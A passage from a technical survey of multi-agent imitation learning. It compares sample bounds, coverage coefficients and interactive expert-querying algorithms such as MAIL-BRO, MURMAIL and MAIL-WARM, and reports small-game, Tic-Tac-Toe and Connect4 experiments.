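$$\max_i \max_{\phi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E}\left[\frac{d_{\phi_i \circ \pi}(s)}{d_E(s)}\; \ell(s)\right].$$

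The ratio turns an average over the experts' states into an average over the states reached under the deviation $\phi_i$. If player 1 leaves the path at once, 90% of the discounted visits are to $x$, compared with 0.1% under the experts. Each recorded visit to $x$ then has a weight of 900, and the failure to guard counts as an error of 1.8 instead of 0.002.

In each round, MALICE runs the current policies with every possible deviation to see which states result. It reweights the recordings for each deviation, takes the largest loss and updates the policies with a no-regret algorithm. If the final policies have a reweighted loss of $\epsilon$, their regret gap is of order $\epsilon u H$.

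Checking every deviation takes an enormous amount of computation. A deviation assigns an action to every combination of state and recommendation, so with 20 states and 3 actions, each player has $3^{60}$ of them, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$. Even the deviations that ignore the recommendation number 3.5 billion. Freihaut and colleagues point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of states. Tang and colleagues leave practical approximations to future work.

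Even with reweighting, only one recording in 1,000 starts in $x$, so the learner has to estimate the loss there from few recordings. This makes a small reweighted loss harder to achieve than a small ordinary one. Tang and colleagues don't calculate how many demonstrations it takes.

### Counting only the states that a deviation reaches

Freihaut and colleagues do calculate this for cloning, under a weaker condition than $\beta$-coverage. Their main results concern two-player zero-sum games. Write $(\mu_E,\nu_E)$ for the two experts' policies, $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$ for the learners' and $V$ for player 1's return. Let $\mu^*$ be a best response to $\hat\nu$, and $\nu^*$ a best response to $\hat\mu$. The concentrability coefficient of the learned pair is

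$$C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu) = \max_{\mu^*,\,s} \frac{d^{\mu^*,\nu_E}(s)}{d^{\mu_E,\nu_E}(s)} + \max_{\nu^*,\,s} \frac{d^{\mu_E,\nu^*}(s)}{d^{\mu_E,\nu_E}(s)}.$$

The visits in the first ratio are those that occur when player 1 takes a best response to player 2's *learner* and plays it against player 2's *expert*. The ratio is infinite if this play reaches a state that the experts never visit.

The Nash gap, adding both players' gains, is $V(\mu^*,\hat\nu) - V(\hat\mu,\nu^*)$. The first step of the proof is to subtract and add the equilibrium value $V(\mu_E,\nu_E)$. Since neither expert can gain by deviating, $V(\mu^*,\nu_E) \le V(\mu_E,\nu_E) \le V(\mu_E,\nu^*)$, and therefore

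$$\text{NashGap} \le \left[V(\mu^*,\hat\nu) - V(\mu^*,\nu_E)\right] + \left[V(\mu_E,\nu^*) - V(\hat\mu,\nu^*)\right].$$

Within each bracket, only one player's policy changes, from expert to learner. The performance difference lemma then gives, for the first bracket,

$$V(\mu^*,\hat\nu) - V(\mu^*,\nu_E) \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\mu^*,\nu_E}}\left[\,\|\hat\nu(\cdot \mid s) - \nu_E(\cdot \mid s)\|_1\right],$$

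where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences. The recordings contain no sample from $d^{\mu^*,\nu_E}$, so the last step is a change of measure. It replaces this distribution with the experts' own and multiplies by the largest ratio between the two. Doing the same for the second bracket gives a Nash gap of at most $C\,\epsilon_{BC}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

With $N$ demonstrations, $|\mathcal S|$ states and at most $|\mathcal A|$ actions per player, the cloning error shrinks like $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/N}$. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem is

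$$\text{NashGap} \le \frac{8\,C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{N}}, \qquad\text{so a gap of } g \text{ takes}\qquad N \approx \frac{64\,C(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)^2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^4 g^2}.$$

The number of demonstrations grows with the square of the coefficient, so doubling the coefficient quadruples it. (The paper's summary table has the coefficient to the first power, which doesn't follow from the theorem.)

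Each ratio is at most $1/\beta$, and it can be finite even if $\beta$ is zero. The ratios don't depend on states that only a joint deviation by both players could reach, or on states that no best response would visit.

The bound can be very pessimistic. In the guarding game where one episode in 1,000 starts at $x$, a learner that never guards has a coefficient of 901. With three states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula requires about $3 \times 10^{12}$ demonstrations for a gap of 1. Yet 3,000 demonstrations have a 95% chance of including an episode that starts at $x$, and one such episode is enough to copy an expert who always guards.

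### Which coefficient matters?

The coefficient in this theorem depends on the learners' behavior. In the original guarding game, where no episode starts in $x$, it is 2 if player 2's learner guards in $x$ and infinite if it doesn't. The experts' coefficient, $C(\mu_E,\nu_E)$, is 2 in both cases. A finite coefficient for the experts therefore doesn't guarantee a finite one for the learners, and nobody can calculate the learners' coefficient before training.

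In their later paper on rates, Freihaut and colleagues use the all-policy coefficient $C_{\max}$, which doesn't depend on the outcome of training. It is the largest value over all pairs of policies, with the larger of the two ratios in place of their sum. It covers best responses to any policy a learner might end up with, including moves that would be foolish against the experts. Ignoring other factors, cloning needs at most on the order of $C_{\max}^2/g^2$ demonstrations. The new lower bound shows that, for every method that learns from a fixed dataset, there is a game in which it needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/g^2$ demonstrations.

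The proof uses the three-state game from the previous section, in which player 2 can start a contest similar to matching pennies. It compares two versions of the game with slightly different contest payoffs. If the payoffs differ by 0.1, for example, player 1's equilibrium probability of choosing the first action is 0.476 in one version and 0.488 in the other. The learner needs about 1,900 observed choices for this difference to equal one standard error, and halving the difference in payoffs roughly quadruples that number. If only one recording in $C_{\max}$ includes the contest, the learner needs $C_{\max}$ times as many recordings. Equilibrium play never reaches the contest, so the theorem lets the recorded states come from another distribution, as if someone occasionally started the experts in the contest.

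Freihaut and colleagues call cloning rate-optimal because the upper and lower bounds both grow as $1/g^2$. No method for fixed datasets can improve on that dependence in general. But the bounds differ by a factor of $C_{\max}$ and by factors that depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps. If $C_{\max}$ is 1,000, another method might need only a thousandth of the data without contradicting the theorem.

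Their experiments support the choice of coefficient. In the three-state game, cloning did worse as the recordings covered the contest less well, although the experts' own coefficient stayed the same. They also tested a 72-state game in which two agents race to a goal on a 3-by-3 grid. Cloning's Nash gap levelled off as the data grew, and it did so at a lower value when the experts mixed several equilibria, which spread the recordings over more states. They describe calculating $C_{\max}$ as challenging even for a grid this small, so the coefficient is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

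### Shared features

These coefficients do not account for relationships between states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) studies linear Markov games, in which $k$ known features $\varphi(s,a)$ describe each pair of a state and a player's own action. When the other player follows the expert, the transition probabilities and average rewards are linear in these features.

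Let $\bar\varphi$ be the average feature vector at some step when one player deviates and the other is an expert, and let $\Lambda = \mathbb{E}_E[\varphi\varphi^\top]$ be the matrix that records how often the experts' own features point in each direction. The feature-level coefficient is the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\bar\varphi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \bar\varphi}$$

over steps, players and best responses. It is small if the demonstrations contain many examples in the direction of $\bar\varphi$, even if they don't contain the state itself.

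Suppose that half of the experts' feature vectors are $(1,0)$ and half are $(0,1)$, and that a deviation leads to an unrecorded state with features $(0.6, 0.8)$. The state-level coefficient is infinite, but the feature-level coefficient is 1.41. If only 1% of the experts' vectors were $(0,1)$, the feature-level coefficient would be 8.0. It would be infinite if the unrecorded state had a feature that no recorded state shares.

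To reach a Nash gap of $g$ in a game of $H$ steps, cloning needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $H^5 k/g^2$ times the square of this coefficient, ignoring logarithms and a constant for the size of the linear weights. The formula doesn't include the number of states.

Coarse features help only if they also describe the game and the experts' policies correctly. If all states and actions have the same features, the coefficient is 1, its lowest value, but the linear model then implies that the next state doesn't depend on the current state or action.

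In the grid race, the Nash gap depended on the choice of features. Cloning with 288 features, one for each state and move, fitted the training data perfectly, but the gap remained. It also remained with 80 features based on similarities between states, but fell to zero with 262 features from a linear neural network. The number of features doesn't explain this, since the smallest set failed and the successful set was almost as large as the first. The paper attributes the success to a small feature-level coefficient.

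### When deviating doesn't pay

Bergerault and colleagues look for conditions on the game's incentives instead of its coverage. A policy is a dominant strategy if it is a best response whatever the other players do. If every expert in a game of $n$ players has a dominant strategy, then

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{2n\,\epsilon_{BC}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_{BC}$ is the largest cloning error of any player.

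The bound has no coverage term because each player's best deviation from the learned policies is to act like its own expert. The gain from deviating is then $V_i(\pi_{E,i}, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)$. Subtracting and adding the experts' return $V_i(\pi_E)$ splits this gain into $V_i(\pi_{E,i}, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_E)$ and $V_i(\pi_E) - V_i(\pi)$. By the performance difference lemma, both differences depend on imitation errors weighted by how often the experts visit each state. The first involves the errors of the other $n-1$ players and the second the errors of all $n$, which gives $2n-1$ errors. Bergerault and colleagues round this up to $2n$.

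With two players, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01, the bound is 4, while the largest possible gap is 20. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 400, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 200. Dominant strategies are also rare in games where coordination or deterrence matters. Neither person in the corridor has one, and neither does player 1 in the guarding game.

The extension to other games allows the best response to change a little. Suppose that whenever the other players' average distance from their experts is at most $\epsilon$, every best response to them is within an average distance of $\delta(\epsilon)$ of the player's own expert, with both averages taken over the experts' states. Bergerault and colleagues call this $\delta$-continuity. For two players, it gives

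$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{4\epsilon_{BC} + \delta(\epsilon_{BC})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Dominant strategies correspond to $\delta = 0$. The largest possible value of $\delta$ is 2, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is informative only if $4\epsilon_{BC} + \delta(\epsilon_{BC})$ is below 0.2.

Continuity can fail because of a single rare state. In Bergerault and colleagues' example, the experts reach the decisive state only after a long chain of other states, 73 of them for $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01. Player 2's learner makes a mistake only in that last state, so its average error stays within 0.01. But player 1 then has a best response that differs from the expert's policy in every state, so $\delta$ is 2. The experts visit every state, so an exact match would still give an equilibrium, but that guarantee doesn't imply a useful value of $\delta$ for small errors.

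The condition can also fail in games where cloning is safe. In repeated matching pennies, every policy is a best response to an expert who tosses a fair coin, so $\delta$ is at least 1 however small the error is. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this makes the continuity bound over 100. But if each round is worth 1 or −1, an opponent gains only 0.2 by exploiting a learner that shows heads 51% of the time. The game has only one state, so the concentrability coefficient is 2 and the bound based on it is 4. Continuity is more useful when deviations lead to unrecorded states but aren't attractive.

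Entropy regularisation makes best responses more continuous. With an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$, a player who faces the 51% learner in matching pennies still plays both actions. The best response chooses the better action 60% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 51% at $\lambda = 1$. Bergerault and colleagues tested the effect in a two-player game of tag on a 2-by-3 grid by adding noise to the regularised equilibrium. The Nash gap and the estimated $\delta$ tended to rise with the cloning error, and a stronger entropy bonus reduced $\delta$. They caution that a smaller $\delta$ doesn't necessarily mean a smaller Nash gap, because their bound isn't tight for any particular game.

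A real opponent cares only about return and gets no bonus for acting randomly. If no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ in the regularised game, this opponent can gain at most $\varepsilon + \lambda \log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$. For two actions, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra gain is at most 0.69. A larger bonus makes the best response smoother but also raises the bound on the extra gain.

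### What is hard to compute

All the guarantees so far are upper limits on the Nash gap. Bergerault and colleagues also ask about the most favourable case. Given a game and an error $\epsilon_\rho$ in matching the occupancy measures, they define

$$m(G,\epsilon_\rho) = \min_{\pi_E}\; \min_{\pi:\ \|\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}\|_1 = \epsilon_\rho} \text{NashGap}(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ ranges over all the Nash equilibria of the game. This is the smallest Nash gap that any policies at that distance from an equilibrium can have. They prove that computing it is PPAD-hard, even for one-step games between two players whose payoffs are fully known.

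PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with arbitrary payoffs is among the hardest problems in the class, and most researchers believe that no algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The proof shows that a fast way to compute $m$ would give such an algorithm. The algorithm would make one action at a time very unattractive and check whether $m$ rises, to work out which actions an approximate equilibrium uses. It would then find their probabilities with a linear program.

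The theorem applies only to the exact minimum in arbitrary games, so it doesn't rule out looser bounds or fast methods for special classes of games. For example, linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently in zero-sum matrix games, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Since $m$ is also a minimum over every equilibrium, the theorem doesn't settle how hard the calculation is when the experts' own equilibrium is known.

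The Nash gap of a particular set of learned policies is still easy to compute in a known game with a manageable number of states, because finding each player's best response to the others' learned policies only requires solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The practical obstacle is that a best response depends on the rewards, which are usually unknown in imitation learning.

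## Does being able to question the experts solve the problem?

In the guarding game, player 2's learner is exploitable because the recordings never show what its expert would do in $x$. If the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state it chooses, one question about $x$ is enough to find out that the expert guards there, and player 1 no longer gains by leaving the path. The difficulty is choosing the right states to ask about.

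### From DAgger to BLADES

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, is the standard way to use expert answers with a single agent. The learner runs its current policy, the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner visited, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. A cloned driver that drifts towards the verge can then learn how to steer back, which the expert's own driving may never have shown. If the learner's error averages $\epsilon$ over the states it visits, and one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards, then by the performance difference lemma the loss over $H$ steps is of order $\epsilon u H$.

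DAgger alone doesn't help in the guarding game. Both learners stay on the path, so they never reach $x$ and never query the experts about it. The queries have to cover the states that a deviating player would reach.

BLADES, Tang and colleagues' algorithm for experts who can answer questions, covers those states by running the current policies with every possible deviation by every player and querying the experts along the way. If the resulting error is at most $\epsilon$, the regret gap is of order $\epsilon u H$. MALICE has the same bound, but only if the recordings cover every state. In the guarding game, each player has 64 deviations, and some of player 1's lead to $x$. But the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states, so BLADES is as impractical as MALICE in larger games. The analysis of BLADES also doesn't establish how many answers the experts would have to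 give.

Freihaut and colleagues point out that in games, questioning the experts helps but knowing the transitions doesn't, which is the reverse of the worst-case results for a single agent.

### Asking where a best response leads

Most deviations are harmless, and an opponent who wants to exploit the learners will use a best response. MAIL-BRO, the first of two algorithms by Freihaut and colleagues, therefore assumes a best-response oracle, which takes one player's policy and returns a best response to it.

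In each round, the oracle returns player 1's best response to player 2's current learner $\nu_k$. The algorithm plays the two against each other, draws one state $s$ from the discounted visits, and asks expert 2 for an action there. The learner then multiplies the probability of each action $b$ in that state by

$$\exp\left(-\eta\left(\nu_k(b \mid s) - \mathbf{1}[b = \text{expert's action}]\right)\right)$$

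and rescales, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Player 1's learner goes through the same steps with the roles swapped.

Suppose player 2's learner guards in $x$ only 20% of the time. Leaving the path earns player 1 $9 \times 0.8 = 7.2$ instead of 5, so player 1's best response is to go to $x$, where the expert says to guard. The update multiplies the probability of guarding by $e^{0.8\eta}$ and the probability of not guarding by $e^{-0.8\eta}$. Once the learner guards more than 4/9 of the time, leaving earns less than 5, so the best response is to stay on the path, and the questions about $x$ stop. The learner still differs from its expert in $x$, but player 1 can no longer profit from the difference.

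MAIL-BRO needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ expert answers to reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$. The gap is at most proportional to the square root of the average squared distance between the learners' and the experts' action probabilities, so this average has to fall to order $\varepsilon^2$. It falls like $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds, so $K$ has to be of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The squared distance is convenient because a single expert answer gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

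The weak point is the oracle, which needs the true rewards.

### An opponent that looks for disagreement

MURMAIL, the second algorithm, replaces the best response with an opponent trained to reach states where the learner and the expert disagree. No other opponent, including a best response, leads to more disagreement than a perfectly trained one. If the disagreement is small even against this opponent, the Nash gap is small too. Each round has these steps for player 2's learner:

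1. Hold the learner's policy $\nu_k$ fixed, so that player 1 faces an ordinary Markov decision process.
2. In each state that player 1 visits, ask expert 2 for two independent actions, $B$ and $B'$, and give player 1 the artificial reward
$$\mathbf{1}[B = B'] - 2\nu_k(B \mid s) + \sum_b \nu_k(b \mid s)^2.$$
3. Train player 1 on this reward with UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm that favours actions it has rarely tried.
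4. Let the trained player 1 play against $\nu_k$, draw one state from the discounted visits, and ask expert 2 for an action there.
5. Update $\nu_k$ in that state with the same formula as in MAIL-BRO.

MURMAIL does the same for player 1's learner, with player 2 as the trained opponent. After the last round, it returns the pair of policies from a randomly chosen round.

The artificial reward averages to the squared distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. The second answer corrects for the expert's own randomness. Suppose the expert and the learner each choose between two actions by tossing a fair coin. Comparing a single answer with the learner's probabilities would always give a squared distance of 0.5, even though their policies are identical. With two answers, the reward is 0.5 when the answers agree and −0.5 when they differ, which averages to zero.

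MURMAIL needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds. Each round trains a new opponent, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps with expert answers, so the total is of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$. MURMAIL also queries the experts in states that no sensible opponent would choose, because which disagreements matter cannot be determined without the rewards.

### Exploring first

In their later paper on rates, Freihaut and colleagues avoid training a new opponent in every round. Their algorithm, MAIL-WARM, explores before it imitates, and the experts play the game themselves.

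While expert 2 plays, player 1 practises reaching each state at each step of the game. The reward is 1 for being in the target state at the right step and 0 otherwise, so the practice doesn't use the game's real rewards. The algorithm keeps all the policies that player 1 tries during this warm-up. Player 1 then plays $N$ more episodes against expert 2, each with one of these policies chosen at random. Player 2's learner clones the expert's actions in these episodes. The algorithm then repeats the process with the roles swapped.

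The practice ensures good coverage. Except in states that are very hard to reach, no policy of player 1 visits any state-action pair more than $2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H$ times as often as the new dataset does. This bound replaces the concentrability coefficient, which can be infinite. With three states, two actions and ten steps, the bound is 120. The states that are very hard to reach add little to the error because a deviating player can't reach them often.

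The cloning error on the new dataset shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so the number of answers needed is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The same matching-pennies argument as for fixed datasets shows that no algorithm can improve on this exponent.

The table gives the number of expert answers for two target values of the Nash gap, ignoring constants and all factors other than $\varepsilon$.

| Algorithm | Order | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
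|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| MURMAIL | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | 100,000,000 | 25,600,000,000 |
| MAIL-WARM | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 400 |

The omitted factors can change the ranking. With three states, two actions and an effective horizon of ten steps, they multiply these numbers by about $10^5$ for MAIL-BRO, $3 \times 10^{15}$ for MURMAIL and $2 \times 10^9$ for MAIL-WARM. With these factors included, MAIL-WARM's bound is lower than MAIL-BRO's only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.007. These are worst-case bounds, and a game as simple as the guarding game needs far fewer answers.

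MAIL-WARM's count also leaves out the warm-up, although an expert has to play throughout it. The warm-up adds a term of order $1/\varepsilon$, which doesn't affect the rate but can matter in practice. For the same small game at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the warm-up takes about one and a half times as many expert actions as the rest of the algorithm.

### Features instead of states

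Practising for every state separately is impractical in a large game. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* adapts the idea to linear Markov games with $k$ features. Its algorithm, LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, gives the exploring player a bonus for features that its data don't yet cover. The bonus for a feature vector $\varphi$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\varphi}$, where $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the data so far. After 100 observations of $(1,0)$ and none of $(0,1)$, the square root is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so the player looks for the second.

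As in MAIL-WARM, the other player is an expert, and the learner then clones the expert's actions. The method uses on the order of $H^7k^4/\varepsilon^2$ answers, ignoring logarithms and a constant for the size of the linear weights. This number doesn't depend on the number of states. The paper also extends the method to discounted games without a fixed end, which MAIL-WARM's analysis doesn't cover.

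### Tests in small games

Freihaut and colleagues compared MURMAIL with cloning in a seven-state version of the game from their impossibility proof, averaging over 1,000 runs. The game has several equilibria, only some of which pass through the state where a learner can go wrong. They varied the experts' concentrability coefficient by mixing these equilibria in different proportions.

When the experts never visited the critical state, the coefficient was infinite, and cloning failed no matter how much data it had, while MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap. Cloning converged faster than MURMAIL when the experts divided their play evenly between two equilibria, and also in a random ten-state game where play could start in any state. Questioning the experts is therefore wasteful if ordinary demonstrations already cover the important states.

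Freihaut and colleagues tested MAIL-WARM and MURMAIL in the 72-state grid race, where cloning's Nash gap had levelled off. Both interactive algorithms reduced the gap whether the experts played one equilibrium or a mixture, and MAIL-WARM needed significantly fewer answers than MURMAIL. In the same race, cloning had failed with both the 288-feature and the 80-feature descriptions. LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC succeeded with both and converged faster with 80 features, as the theory predicts.

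### Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4

For larger games, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* proposes DQN-Explore-BC. It takes its features from a neural network that predicts future exploration bonuses and updates them as the network learns. The experts in the tests were programs that play perfectly.

Tic-Tac-Toe has only 765 distinct positions after allowing for rotations and reflections, so the Nash gap can be calculated exactly. DQN-Explore-BC minimised the gap, but cloning with a neural network did not.

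Connect4 has over $4 \times 10^{12}$ positions, too many to calculate a best response, so the paper instead reports how often the learned first player wins against different opponents. One opponent approximates a best response. While losing, it chooses randomly among inferior moves that don't lose at once, to steer the game into positions the learner hasn't seen. As soon as the learner makes a mistake, the opponent plays perfectly. The other opponents choose good moves more often than bad ones, with increasing amounts of randomness.

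| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC wins | Cloning wins |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

The first player can always force a win in Connect4, so a perfect copy of the expert would score 100% in every row. If a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the learner's average result against the approximate best response is at most 0.21, compared with 1 for perfect play. The Nash gap, which adds both players' gains, is at least 0.79 for DQN-Explore-BC and at least 1 for cloning. Questioning the expert made the learner much harder to beat, but the learner was still easy to exploit.

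The paper also tested whether random moves could replace the exploration bonus. On a 5-by-5 grid, random exploration worked slightly better than the bonus. In a game where only one sequence of moves leads to the critical state, random exploration would take 128 attempts on average to reach it once. It performed poorly in this game, while DQN-Explore brought exploitability to zero. Random exploration is therefore a reasonable first choice only when the important states are easy to reach.

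### What the experts would have to do

Every expert in these tests was a computed policy, which can answer any number of questions about any state, but a person may not be able to. Answering one question per second without a break, a person would need over three years to give the 100 million answers in MURMAIL's row of the table and under three hours to give the 10,000 for MAIL-BRO.

The quality of the answers also matters. The proofs assume each answer comes from a fixed equilibrium policy, even in states the expert would normally never reach. Suppose player 2's expert has never had to guard in $x$ and, when asked, would guard only 30% of the time. Player 1 can then earn $9 \times 0.7 = 6.3$ by leaving the path, so a learner that copies these answers exactly lets player 1 gain 1.3. The recordings would look the same as those of an expert who always guards.

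Answers from different experts also have to fit together. In the corridor, one person might say they would step right, and the other, asked separately, might say they would step left. Each answer belongs to some equilibrium, but learners that copy both would block each other for ever. If an equilibrium requires randomising, the experts would have to choose at random each time they are asked, which people don't do reliably.

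MAIL-WARM avoids hypothetical questions by having the expert play, but the expert's partner tries to reach every state it can. On a road, this would include states just before a collision, so the experts would need a simulator. A learner that has only recordings of highway traffic or old football matches has no expert to question. Freihaut and colleagues acknowledge that their interactive setting applies to fewer real situations for this reason.

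The requirement is easier to meet when the expert is a slow program that a fast network is trained to imitate. In a board game, the program can be queried about any position, and exploration is safe.

### Other ways to fill the gap

Demonstrations of the expert responding to deviations are the closest substitute for questions. A sparring partner could try unusual attacks while the expert defends, and the learner could clone the defence. Freihaut and colleagues cite results showing a similar requirement for learning equilibria from fixed datasets that include rewards, where the data must cover what happens when one player deviates alone. Using demonstrations requires neither a live expert during training nor answers to hypothetical questions, but someone has to anticipate which deviations matter, because the learner will still have no example of how the expert defends against an attack that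 was left out.

Freihaut and colleagues also consider recordings from several equilibria, which together cover more states than recordings from one, but they regard this as rarely realistic. Recordings from several equilibria wouldn't help in the guarding game, because no equilibrium visits $x$. If player 1 ever went there, player 2's best response would be to guard every time, and player 1 would do better by staying on the path.

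If the rewards are known, the learners can work out the missing behaviour themselves. In the guarding game, the rewards show that player 2 should guard in $x$. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium protects both players, so a learner that can solve the game doesn't need demonstrations. In other games, demonstrations still help learners choose an equilibrium. For example, a learner that solved the corridor without them might always step left in a country where people step right. But known rewards remove the main reason for imitation, and finding an equilibrium can be intractable.

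Existing recordings could at least reduce the number of questions. Freihaut and colleagues suggest starting MURMAIL from cloned policies, so that it explores mainly states outside the recordings. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* proposes questioning the experts only about regions the recordings cover poorly, or not at all if the recordings are good enough. Deciding this in advance would require estimating the feature-level coefficient. The paper's first attempts to do so failed, and they suggest that the problem may be hard even with a best-response oracle.

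### Is this still occupancy matching?

These algorithms compare action probabilities state by state, as cloning does, but choose the states differently. None of them has a discriminator or matches occupancy measures directly. In MAIL-WARM, the occupancy measures match as a by-product. Its data cover the states that any policy of player 1 could reach against expert 2, including those on the experts' usual path, so a small cloning error there also keeps the value gap small.

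Occupancy matching could use the same information if it compared the learners with the experts under each deviation. If player 1 leaves the path, once against expert 2 and once against a learner that never guards, the expert's table has 9 discounted visits to guarding in $x$ and the learner's has 9 to not guarding. A discriminator could easily tell these tables apart. An exact match under every deviation would reduce the response to each deviation to zero, whatever the rewards. But the experts would have to play against the deviating player to produce these tables. Their actions would then be available as labels, and cloning them would be simpler than training a discriminator.
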